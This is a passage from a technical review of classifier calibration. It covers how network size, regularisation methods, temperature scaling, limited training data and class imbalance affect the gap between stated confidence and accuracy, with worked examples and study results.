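Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of size on a far larger sample in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. They used networks from a benchmark for architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. The benchmark contains 39,234 convolutional designs, each trained on three datasets, for a total of 117,702 networks. Of these designs, 6,466 differ in the operations inside their building blocks, and 32,768 share one layout but differ in the number of filters per layer.

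The effect of model size on calibration differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as the smallest networks grew, then improved as networks grew further. On a smaller version of ImageNet with 120 classes, calibration worsened with size, and ECE rose from 3% to 8% as networks became wider. Guo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 resemble the ImageNet results.

Memorisation could produce both patterns. Suppose a small network fits its training set poorly and is roughly calibrated, while a large one fits it completely and has a mean confidence of 0.98 on new images. On a hard dataset where the large network is right 70% of the time, its signed gap is +0.28. On an easy dataset where it is right 94% of the time, the gap is only +0.04, and a still larger network with 96% accuracy would have a gap of at most +0.04, even at full confidence. On an easy dataset, ECE can therefore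 rise as networks become large enough to fit the training set, then fall as their errors become rarer. Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The same ceiling may explain why, among designs with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had lower ECE. The full set of 6,466 designs showed no such pattern. These results contradict a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but they don't show that higher accuracy generally improves calibration.

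How well calibrated a design was also depended on the dataset. The ranking of designs by ECE on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to the ranking on CIFAR-100 and unrelated to the ranking on the shrunken ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet rankings were negatively correlated.

### How four methods limit confidence

Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns the true class a probability of one. Weight decay, label smoothing and mixup move this minimum to a lower probability for at least some inputs. Focal loss instead weakens the push towards one.

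**Weight decay** leaves the target at one and makes large logits costly. Take two classes, and suppose a linear classifier gets every training example right with a margin equal to the length $s$ of its weight vector. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\ln(1 + e^{-s}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2,$$

which is lowest where $s(1 + e^s) = 1/\lambda$. The confidence at that point is 0.995 for $\lambda = 0.001$, 0.97 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.84 for $\lambda = 0.1$. In the earlier example with 10% test errors, a penalty of about 0.046 would give the calibrated confidence of 0.90. Any stronger penalty would make the classifier underconfident. Since the training error is zero throughout, only held-out data can reveal the right value.

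**Label smoothing** with $K$ classes and smoothing $\varepsilon$ gives the true class a target of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ instead of 1, and every other class a target of $\varepsilon/K$ instead of 0. With 10 classes and smoothing of 0.1, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. (Another version divides the 0.1 among the nine wrong classes only, so the true class gets 0.90.) Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the loss on a training image is smallest at a confidence of 0.91. The network reaches this when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. The loss there is 0.50, and raising the confidence to 0.999 would increase it to 0.82.

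Confidence on new images can fall far below the training target, so smoothing of 0.1 can suit networks that are right less than 91% of the time. The best strength still depends on accuracy. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tried five strengths between 0.01 and 0.09 on 32-layer residual networks. ECE was lowest with 0.01 on SVHN, where accuracy was about 95%, with 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (90%) and with 0.09 on CIFAR-100 (64%). The CIFAR-100 network had a target of 0.91 but an ECE of only 2.3%, so its mean confidence on test images cannot have exceeded 0.66.

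**Mixup** blends the inputs as well as the targets. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by only 0.85. The best difference rises to 2.2 for a 90/10 blend and 4.6 for a 99/1 blend, and it grows without limit as the blend approaches a pure cat picture. Mixup therefore does not directly cap confidence on unblended images. It restrains that confidence only because a network whose logits change gradually cannot produce moderate logits for blends and extreme logits for very similar unblended images.

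**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy of an example by a factor that shrinks as the network gets more confident in the true class. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the loss is

$$-(1 - p)^\gamma \ln p,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derive its effect on the gradient, the slope of the loss that determines how far each training step moves the weights. For the last layer, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

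$$g(p, \gamma) = (1 - p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1 - p)^{\gamma - 1} \ln p .$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.29 at $p = 0.1$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. Examples that the network gets badly wrong therefore change the weights slightly more than before, and examples that it confidently gets right barely change them.

For an example with a single label, focal loss still reaches its minimum only at a probability of one, so on a memorised training set it slows the growth of confidence but does not limit it. It does limit confidence where labels conflict, because it is not a proper loss. If 90% of a group of identical-looking inputs belong to one of two classes, cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.90 for that class, while focal loss is lowest at about 0.77 with $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.65 with $\gamma = 3$. With $\gamma = 3$, a network that minimised focal loss on unlimited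 data would be underconfident by about 25 percentage points on these inputs.

### Where the test loss rises

In their paper on focal loss, Mukhoti and colleagues investigated the rise in test loss that Guo and colleagues had observed. They trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy and cut the step size by a factor of ten after epoch 150. The average test loss and the ECE both rose from then on. The loss on correctly classified test images was still falling, so the entire increase came from the misclassified images, for which the network gave increasingly confident wrong answers.

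They then trained three more networks using focal loss, with $\gamma$ set to 1, 2 and 3. The loss on misclassified images rose much less in these networks, and the one with $\gamma = 3$ was the best calibrated. Early in training, the focal-loss networks had larger weights in the last layer than the cross-entropy network. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated.

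The last layer's weights grow just as ECE rises, and this timing is better evidence about the cause than the lower ECE is. Any change that reduces confidence will reduce overconfidence, whatever caused the overconfidence. Temperature scaling does so after training has ended, but that does not show that the lack of a temperature made the network overconfident. The memorisation account predicts the timing, though the weight growth and the rise in ECE could still share some other cause.

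When $\gamma$ is about 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes while the probability of the true class is still around 0.5, and training fails. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a schedule with $\gamma = 5$ for examples whose true class has a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. On CIFAR-100, this schedule cut the ECE of the 50-layer network from 17.5% to 4.5%, while test error stayed at about 23%. Stopping the cross-entropy run at the epoch with the best validation ECE also improved calibration, but test error was significantly higher.

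### Calibration after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues accept that regularised networks are better calibrated at the end of training. But they argue that most users can also apply temperature scaling, and that regularised networks are then often worse calibrated than unregularised ones. The table gives the ECE they measured before and after scaling, averaged over five runs. For 20 Newsgroups, a text dataset, they used an 8-layer CNN.

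| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0% → 0.7% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% → 3.1% | 5.9% → 5.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Before scaling, cross-entropy has the highest ECE in every row. After scaling, it has the lowest or ties for the lowest, although several of the differences are too small to matter. A penalty on the size of the logits was also tested. After scaling, it did better than cross-entropy on 20 Newsgroups but worse on the image datasets.

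A simplified two-class example shows how this can happen. Half of the test inputs are easy and half are hard, and a cross-entropy network and a regularised network both get 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones right. The cross-entropy network has confidences of 0.9994 on the easy inputs and 0.94 on the hard ones, for an ECE of 0.12. A temperature of 2.5 lowers these confidences to about 0.95 and 0.75, which brings the ECE almost to zero. The regularised network has confidences of 0.87 and 0.83. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is only 0.08, but no temperature reduces that ECE noticeably, because the two confidences are too close. The network stays underconfident on the easy inputs and overconfident on the hard ones.

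Wang and colleagues found signs of this compression in their networks. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, and they treated images learned late as hard. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range, where images learned early were hard to distinguish from those learned late. After temperature scaling, the regularised CIFAR-10 networks were still overconfident on their less confident predictions.

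They also tried the opposite of regularisation, a loss of $-(1 + p)^\gamma \ln p$ that gives more weight to examples on which the network is confident. As they expected, it generally increased overconfidence before scaling. After scaling, however, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did not help on SVHN, and a mild focal loss was the best loss on 20 Newsgroups.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser to minimise ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. This biases the comparison in favour of the regularised networks before scaling and may bias it against them afterwards. For label smoothing, they partly address this concern by showing that stronger smoothing gave a higher ECE even with the best temperature at each epoch.

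In contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss usually still helped after temperature scaling. Their 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 then had an ECE of 3.4% with cross-entropy and 2.0% with the focal schedule, and focal loss also did better on most of their other datasets and networks. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and neither paper explains the conflict. There is good evidence that focal loss reduces overconfidence in networks that memorise small image datasets, but whether it still helps after temperature scaling probably depends on the training recipe.

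Tao and colleagues' much larger sample supports a weaker version of the objection. Across their 6,466 CIFAR-10 designs, the ranking by ECE before scaling was almost unrelated to the ranking afterwards. Noise may explain part of this, since the ECE values after scaling are small and their ranking changed greatly with the number of bins. Either way, a low ECE straight after training is a poor guide to which network will be best calibrated after scaling.

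Compression also matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to check. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the figure was 94% with cross-entropy, 92% with focal loss, 90% with mixup and only 73% with label smoothing. Temperature scaling cannot repair this because it leaves the order of confidences largely intact. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) similarly found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for filtering out wrong predictions by their low confidence. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the same of most methods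 of estimating confidence.

### Changing the loss can cause underconfidence

If focal loss and label smoothing work by counteracting memorisation, they should overcorrect where a network has memorised little. ImageNet offers a test because Singh and colleagues' 50-layer network reached a training accuracy of only about 78% on it, compared with over 99% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its ECE on ImageNet with cross-entropy was already low, at 3.4%. Label smoothing raised this to 5.9% and focal loss to 8.2%, while mixup lowered it to 1.8%.

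ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the results on ImageNet-v2, a later test set collected in the same way, suggest that the increase came from underconfidence. All the networks were about 12.5 percentage points less accurate on this set. The ECE of the cross-entropy network rose to 8.1%, as expected of a network that was already overconfident. ECE fell to 3.6% with label smoothing and 4.8% with focal loss. A drop in accuracy can bring accuracy closer to confidence if confidence was previously too low.

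Mukhoti and colleagues' own table contains clearer cases, because it gives the best temperatures. On Tiny-ImageNet, another reduced version of ImageNet, cross-entropy had an ECE of 15.3% and a best temperature of 1.4, while label smoothing had an ECE of 15.2% and a best temperature of 0.7. Label smoothing had replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence, which ECE alone would not have shown. On a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1% and lowered the best temperature from 1.8 to 0.5.

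Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, compared several methods that build calibration into training and confirmed that changing the loss alone can make networks underconfident rather than overconfident, or overconfident in some confidence ranges and underconfident in others. Calibration also fluctuated from epoch to epoch, and final calibration depended on the dataset and the architecture. Methods with a single modified loss trained stably and calibrated well but lost accuracy, whereas methods that combined losses in two phases were more accurate but less stable and worse calibrated. *Socrates Loss* proposes a loss with an additional "unknown" class to ease this trade-off.

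Enough studies have reported negative results that the value of these methods is in dispute. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, cite a dozen such reports in a review of regularisation and related training methods. They attribute the mixed record to these methods penalising quantities that have no direct link to calibration error. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the target by the same amount whether the network will be right on 99% of new images or on 60%. They also note that these methods often reduce accuracy and require retraining the network, which is a burden if it is already in use.

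## Overconfidence from too little data without memorisation

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a model with far fewer parameters than training examples can be overconfident, even when it has exactly the right form for the data. The memorisation account doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a model that can fit every training label.

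### Logistic regression with the right model

Their setting is very favourable for learning. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. An input belongs to the first class with probability $\sigma(w^* \cdot x)$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The learner fits logistic regression to $n$ examples, many more than $d$, by minimising cross-entropy with no penalty on the weights. The fitted vector $w$ gives a stated probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ for each input.

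The model can represent the true probabilities, and $w$ would equal $w^*$ with unlimited data. It has too few parameters to fit all the labels, which are partly random, so the training loss is minimised at finite weights.

The theorem concerns the limit in which $n$ and $d$ grow together while $d/n$ stays at a fixed small value. At every stated probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the true probability is then lower than $p$. Below 0.5 it is higher, by symmetry, so the classifier is overconfident in whichever class it predicts. For small $d/n$ the gap is approximately

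$$C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n},$$

with a positive constant $C_p$ that depends on $p$ and on the length of $w^*$. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap. The average calibration error over all predictions is proportional to $d/n$ as well, whereas an earlier general bound had only ruled out errors larger than the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Classical statistics holds $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, so the gap at a given $p$ is a random quantity of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ that is about as likely to be negative as positive. The systematic part of the gap matters when there are many parameters. With 100 parameters and 2,000 examples, $d/n$ is 0.05 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.02, and Bai and colleagues' simulation of this case shows overconfidence at every level.

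### How long the weights are and where they point

The gap has a closed form. An input receives the stated probability $p$ when its score $w \cdot x$ equals $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. This fixes the component of $x$ along $w$ but leaves the perpendicular components free. If $a$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$, the true score $w^* \cdot x$ is the sum of a fixed part, from the direction that the two vectors share, and a normally distributed part, from the direction that $w$ misses. The true probability is the average over that second part:

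$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|w\|}\cos a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + \sin a\,\|w^*\|\,Z\right)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

Overconfidence can therefore come from a weight vector that is too long or one that points in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose $\|w^*\| = 1$, $\|w\| = 1.3$ and $\cos a = 0.95$, an angle of about 18 degrees. A stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20. The fixed part of the true score is then 2.20 × 0.95 / 1.3 = 1.61, and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.31. The sigmoid of 1.61 is 0.833, and averaging over the random part lowers it to 0.828. The table shows the two errors separately.

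| Fitted weights | Length | cos $a$ | True probability at a stated 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Too long | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.844 |
| Wrong direction | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.886 |
| Both | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.828 |
| Wrong direction, shortened | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.901 |

In the last row, the classifier's weights still have the wrong direction and it makes just as many mistakes, but the weights are short enough to compensate. This is nearly the condition in Berta and colleagues' theory, where the right length for the weights depends on their direction. When both direction and length are wrong, a predicted probability of 0.60 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.57, and 0.99 corresponds to about 0.965. The gap is widest between these two predictions.

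Scarce data make the fitted vector too long and also tilt it away from $w^*$. The fitted vector is approximately a slightly stretched copy of $w^*$ plus a random perpendicular error, which causes the tilt and adds to the length. Each of the $d$ directions contributes error with variance proportional to $1/n$, so the squared length of the total error is proportional to $d/n$. With $\|w^*\| = 1$ and 20 examples per parameter, a first-order calculation from Bai and colleagues' formulas gives a length of about 1.16 and a cosine of about 0.91. A stated probability of 0.90 is then too high by roughly six percentage points. With 100 examples per parameter, the excess is a little over one point.

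The excess length of $w$ cannot be detected from the training data. Logistic regression has already minimised the training loss, so rescaling $w$ would not lower it, although a shorter vector would do better on new inputs. This is a milder form of the gap between training and test loss that memorisation produces. The weights fit chance patterns in the labels without fitting every label.

### Simulations and a test on photographs

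Bai and colleagues simulated the setting with $d = 100$, a true weight vector of length 1 and $d/n$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, the last of which corresponds to only 400 examples. They generated five datasets for each value and computed the gap exactly from the closed form, which avoided test-set noise. The classifier was overconfident at every ratio, and more so as $d/n$ increased. With only 100 parameters, the average simulated curves nearly matched the theoretical limit for infinitely many parameters.

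They also ran multiclass logistic regression on the raw pixels of the first five CIFAR-10 classes. This gives 25,000 training images with 3,072 values each, a ratio of values per image to images of about 0.12. Pixels aren't normally distributed, and nobody expects the true labels to follow a linear model, but the classifier was still overconfident. The researchers then replaced the true labels with random ones drawn from the fitted classifier's probabilities, which made a linear model correct by construction. Overconfidence was more severe than with the true labels, so a wrong model can't fully explain the overconfidence in this test.

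### Why the direction depends on curvature

The sigmoid is concave for positive scores, so averaging it over a spread of these scores gives less than its value at the average score. Suppose inputs with the same stated probability have a true score of 1 or 3, equally often. Their average score is 2, for which the sigmoid is 0.88, but the average of the two true probabilities, 0.73 and 0.95, is 0.84. Any variation in the true score that the fitted classifier misses therefore pulls the average true probability towards one half.

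Bai and colleagues extended the theorem to other functions that turn a score into a probability (activation functions). For each function, they assumed that it gives the true label probabilities and that the learner uses the matching loss. The constant in the gap is then the sum of two terms. The first comes mainly from the length of the weights and is always positive at confidence levels above 0.5. The second is positive where the function is concave and negative where it is convex. So when $d/n$ is small, the classifier is overconfident at any level above 0.5 where the function is concave. It is underconfident only where the function is convex enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

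They constructed such a function,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } -2\pi \le z \le 2\pi,$$

which equals 0 below this range and 1 above it. It is almost flat near a score of zero and then curves upward. In simulations it produced underconfidence, but only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. The function is convex all the way up to a probability of 0.75, so over most of its convex range the excess length still won. No function can give underconfidence at every level, because a probability that climbs from one half towards one has to flatten somewhere. The exception is a curiosity in practice, but it proves that overconfidence isn't an automatic consequence of fitting the right model to limited data.

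The theorem covers only unregularised linear models with Gaussian inputs. A penalty on the weights would generally reduce the gap, as Bai and colleagues point out, provided that it shortened the weights without tilting them much further. The theory also gives no value for $d$ in a deep network, which may have more parameters than training examples and learns its own features.

### Scarce data do not make overconfidence inevitable

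*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies the role of regularisation. The inputs are again Gaussian, but the true probabilities follow the cumulative normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, with an adjustable amount of label noise. The learner still fits logistic regression, now with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights.

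Clarté and colleagues compare logistic regression with the best possible classifier, which averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. They prove that this classifier is calibrated at every level of confidence, however few examples there are. In one of their settings, with ten examples per dimension, it misclassifies 17.3% of new cases. Logistic regression without a penalty misclassifies 17.4%, but is overconfident. Someone who knew the true weights would misclassify 14.8%. Having too little data makes any learner less accurate, but the overconfidence comes from using a single fitted vector as if it were certain to be right.

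With heavy label noise, they also tracked the gap at a stated probability of 0.75 as the number of examples grew. Below about 2.4 examples per dimension, a linear classifier can fit all the labels, so the unpenalised weights grow without limit. In the closed form, the fixed part of the true score then shrinks to zero and the random part averages out to a probability of one half, so the gap reaches its maximum of 0.25. With more data the gap falls, but it levels off near 0.0011 because the sigmoid can't match the shape of the true probabilities exactly. The $d/n$ law thus depends on having the right model, although an error of about a tenth of a percentage point would rarely matter.

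As the penalty gets stronger, the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. Users normally choose $\lambda$ by minimising either the error rate or the loss on validation data. The two choices gave almost the same accuracy in this setting, but for most amounts of data and noise, choosing by loss left much less overconfidence. With few examples, it gave slight underconfidence. When there was a lot of both data and noise, choosing by error rate left less overconfidence. Guo and colleagues' weight-decay experiment has the same pattern, with accuracy peaking at a weaker penalty than calibration.

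### More parameters for the same data

In Bai and colleagues' model, the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so adding parameters also makes the problem larger. The $d/n$ law therefore can't show which of the two increases overconfidence. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates them with a random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the last layer is trained. Widening the first layer adds parameters without changing the inputs or their true relation to the labels.

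Clarté and colleagues fixed the number of examples at twice the input dimension, with labels so noisy that even a classifier with the true probabilities would get 33% of cases wrong. With a vanishing penalty, the network was overconfident at every width. The gap at a stated probability of 0.75 rose to its maximum of 0.25 near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network can just fit all the training labels, and fell again in wider networks. Test error follows the same pattern, known as double descent. They conclude that extra parameters can improve calibration when the number of examples stays fixed.

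The decline presumably depends on a penalty that is small but not zero, because with no penalty the last-layer weights would diverge at every width beyond the threshold and the gap would stay at 0.25. The results with tuned penalties are more relevant to practice. Choosing $\lambda$ for the lowest error removed the peak in test error, but the network stayed overconfident and its calibration gap still peaked. Choosing it for the lowest loss gave better calibration, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it became wider.

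Temperature scaling removed the peak and left a gap of only about 0.1 percentage points. Combined with the penalty chosen for accuracy, it gave both the lowest error and very good calibration. The Laplace approximation, which approximates averaging over many weight vectors with little computation, was less reliable because it always lowers confidence. This improves calibration in an overconfident network but worsens it in one that is already calibrated.

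Theory gives a reason to expect such a simple correction to work here. For linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that the angle between the fitted and true weights can be estimated consistently without knowing the true weights. A predictor that uses this angle is calibrated when the numbers of examples and features are both large and comparable. Under further conditions, Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the logit, converges to the same predictor. These results are for fixed features, but deep networks learn their features from the same limited data.

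### Training-set size in deep networks

The most direct experiment varies only the number of training images. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained a 28-layer residual network on 5%, 10%, 60% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images. Overconfidence grew as the training set shrank. They attribute this to lower accuracy, as the network remained confident while getting more images wrong.

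In a related experiment, they cut half of the classes to 50 images each and left the other half at full size. On test images from the small classes, accuracy was 39.6% and mean confidence was 72.8%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 33 percentage points. On the full classes, accuracy was 84.1% and mean confidence was 90.9%, a gap of about 7 points. These results combine the effects of scarcity and class imbalance, because the network also learned that half the classes were rare.

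Zhao and colleagues explain the effect through memorisation. They prove that, for some problems, a classifier becomes almost fully confident whether it is trained on a small set or one 30 times larger, but only the larger set includes a rare type of input that it must see in training to classify correctly. With 100 examples in the small set, the guaranteed difference in accuracy is only 0.05 percentage points. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size on CIFAR-100.

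Carrell and colleagues trained vision transformers on eight fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 car and truck images, and ECE rose almost linearly with the final test error. These networks could easily fit their training sets, so here too a shortage of data acted together with memorisation. Their network that saw new images in every epoch is more informative about the mechanism Bai and colleagues describe. Its ECE was at most about 0.05, so any overconfidence without memorisation was only a few percentage points in that set-up.

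Outside photographs, the evidence is mixed. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration* tested several types of classifier on three datasets from mechanics.

*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) shows that larger training sets consistently lowered both error and ECE within each type of classifier. For ensembles, which average several networks, the correlation between error and ECE across training-set sizes was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.98 on the three datasets. Across types of classifier, however, those with low error did not reliably have low ECE.

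*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports no such trend for a text classifier fine-tuned on labels from a language model. ECE was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 with all of it. Results varied about as much between repeated runs as between training-set sizes. The training procedure also refitted temperatures on a held-back part of each training set, and at the smallest size that part had only 14 items. The figures therefore measure calibration after this correction and can't show how the amount of data affected the network's own confidence.

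## Class imbalance, base rates and rare classes

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with reduced CIFAR-100 classes combined a shortage of images with a difference in class frequencies between training and testing. Researchers call both problems class imbalance, but either can occur without the other. If 1% of the patients in a million records have a disease, there are 10,000 cases, which is plenty to learn from, and the low percentage doesn't harm calibration if the disease is equally common where the classifier is used. A set with ten photographs of each of 100 animals is balanced, but every class has too few examples.

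### How a change in base rates alters probabilities

Label shift is a change in the classes' base rates, also called priors, while each class looks the same as before. For example, a disease may look the same on scans in a screening programme as in a specialist clinic, but affect a far smaller share of the patients.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to a classifier. For a scan $x$, the odds of disease ($D$) against health ($H$) are

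$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(H \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid D)}{P(x \mid H)} \cdot \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares how often diseased and healthy patients have such a scan. Label shift leaves it unchanged and alters only the second factor, the prior odds. To correct a stated probability, one converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio of the true prior odds to the prior odds in training:

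$$\text{true odds} = \text{stated odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate of the disease.

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, but only 1% of patients have the disease where it is used. A predicted disease probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. The prior odds of disease are 1 in training and 1/99 in use, so the true odds are 9/99, or about 0.091. The prediction is therefore correct with probability 0.091/1.091, which is about 0.083, or one time in twelve.

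| Stated probability after balanced training | True probability at 10% prevalence | True probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With more than two classes, the prior correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its base rate in use to its base rate in training, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same as adding the logarithm of each class's ratio to its logit. Temperature scaling can't replace this correction because it never changes the predicted class, which the correction often should do, as it does here from "disease" to "healthy".

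The correction works only if the classifier was calibrated at the base rates of its training set and the user knows the new base rate. If the prevalence were 2% instead of 1%, the stated 0.90 would correspond to a probability of 0.155. If the screening programme finds the disease at an earlier, less visible stage, the likelihood ratio changes too, and adjusting the base rates cannot correct the probabilities.

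Pooled top-label calibration can miss this kind of error completely. Suppose a classifier outputs only 0.9 or 0.1 and correctly identifies 90% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones. It is calibrated on balanced data. For 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, the results are as follows.

| Prediction | Confidence | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
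| Healthy | 0.9 | 10 | 8,910 | 99.9% |

The classifier is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 patients and its confidence is always 0.9, so its ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 82 percentage points when it predicts disease and underconfident by 10 when it predicts no disease.

### Resampling and class weighting

People who train classifiers on imbalanced data often create this shift themselves by resampling it. Random undersampling discards cases of the common class until the classes are equal in size, and random oversampling repeats cases of the rare class. SMOTE adds artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) notes that undersampling is often recommended for large datasets but biases the predictions, because the model learns from a distribution that differs from that of new data.

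Class weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on each rare case by a weight $w$. Take a group of similar patients, a share $q$ of whom have the disease. The average weighted cross-entropy for a stated probability $p$ is

$$-w\,q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest where $p/(1-p) = w\,q/(1-q)$. The classifier's odds are thus $w$ times the true odds. With a weight of 99, a patient whose true probability is 0.083 gets a stated probability of 0.90, exactly as after resampling.

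The derivation assumes that the training data include several similar patients with different outcomes. A network that fits every training label can bring each weighted loss towards zero by increasing its logits, whatever the weights are. Weighting therefore has minimal effect when the training classes are separable, as Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. In that case the usual prior correction would adjust for a distortion that is largely absent.

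### Evidence from medical prediction

According to the formula, resampling to equal classes should make the log-odds of every prediction too high by the logarithm of the ratio of the balanced to the true prior odds. Medical statisticians measure this error with the calibration intercept, the constant that, added to all predicted log-odds, makes them fit the observed outcomes. It is zero for a model with no overall bias and negative for one that overestimates risk.

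van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an event rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each they fitted logistic regression, with and without a penalty on the weights, to 2,000 simulated datasets and tested it on 100,000 new patients. Without resampling, the median calibration intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. With resampling they were −0.7 or lower at a 30% event rate, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Bayes' rule predicts −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6.

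Resampling never raised the models' median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Refitting the intercept on the original training data brought nearly all the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The exception was a model with 24 predictors that undersampling had left with about 25 events and 25 non-events. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the predictions too extreme, which refitting the intercept can't correct.

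The same researchers predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 women with a tumour, 20% of which were malignant. The calibration intercept was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling; the formula gives −1.44. AUROC was about 0.80 with and without resampling. A clinic that used the resampled models to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than good by the standard measure of clinical benefit, because it would have referred too many women with benign tumours.

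*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended these findings to real data on 605,842 patients from ten datasets and to several kinds of model, including a neural network. The table compares some of the models' calibration intercepts with the values predicted from the event rate alone.

| Task and model | Event rate | Predicted intercept | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling |
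|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in a survey, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | +2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
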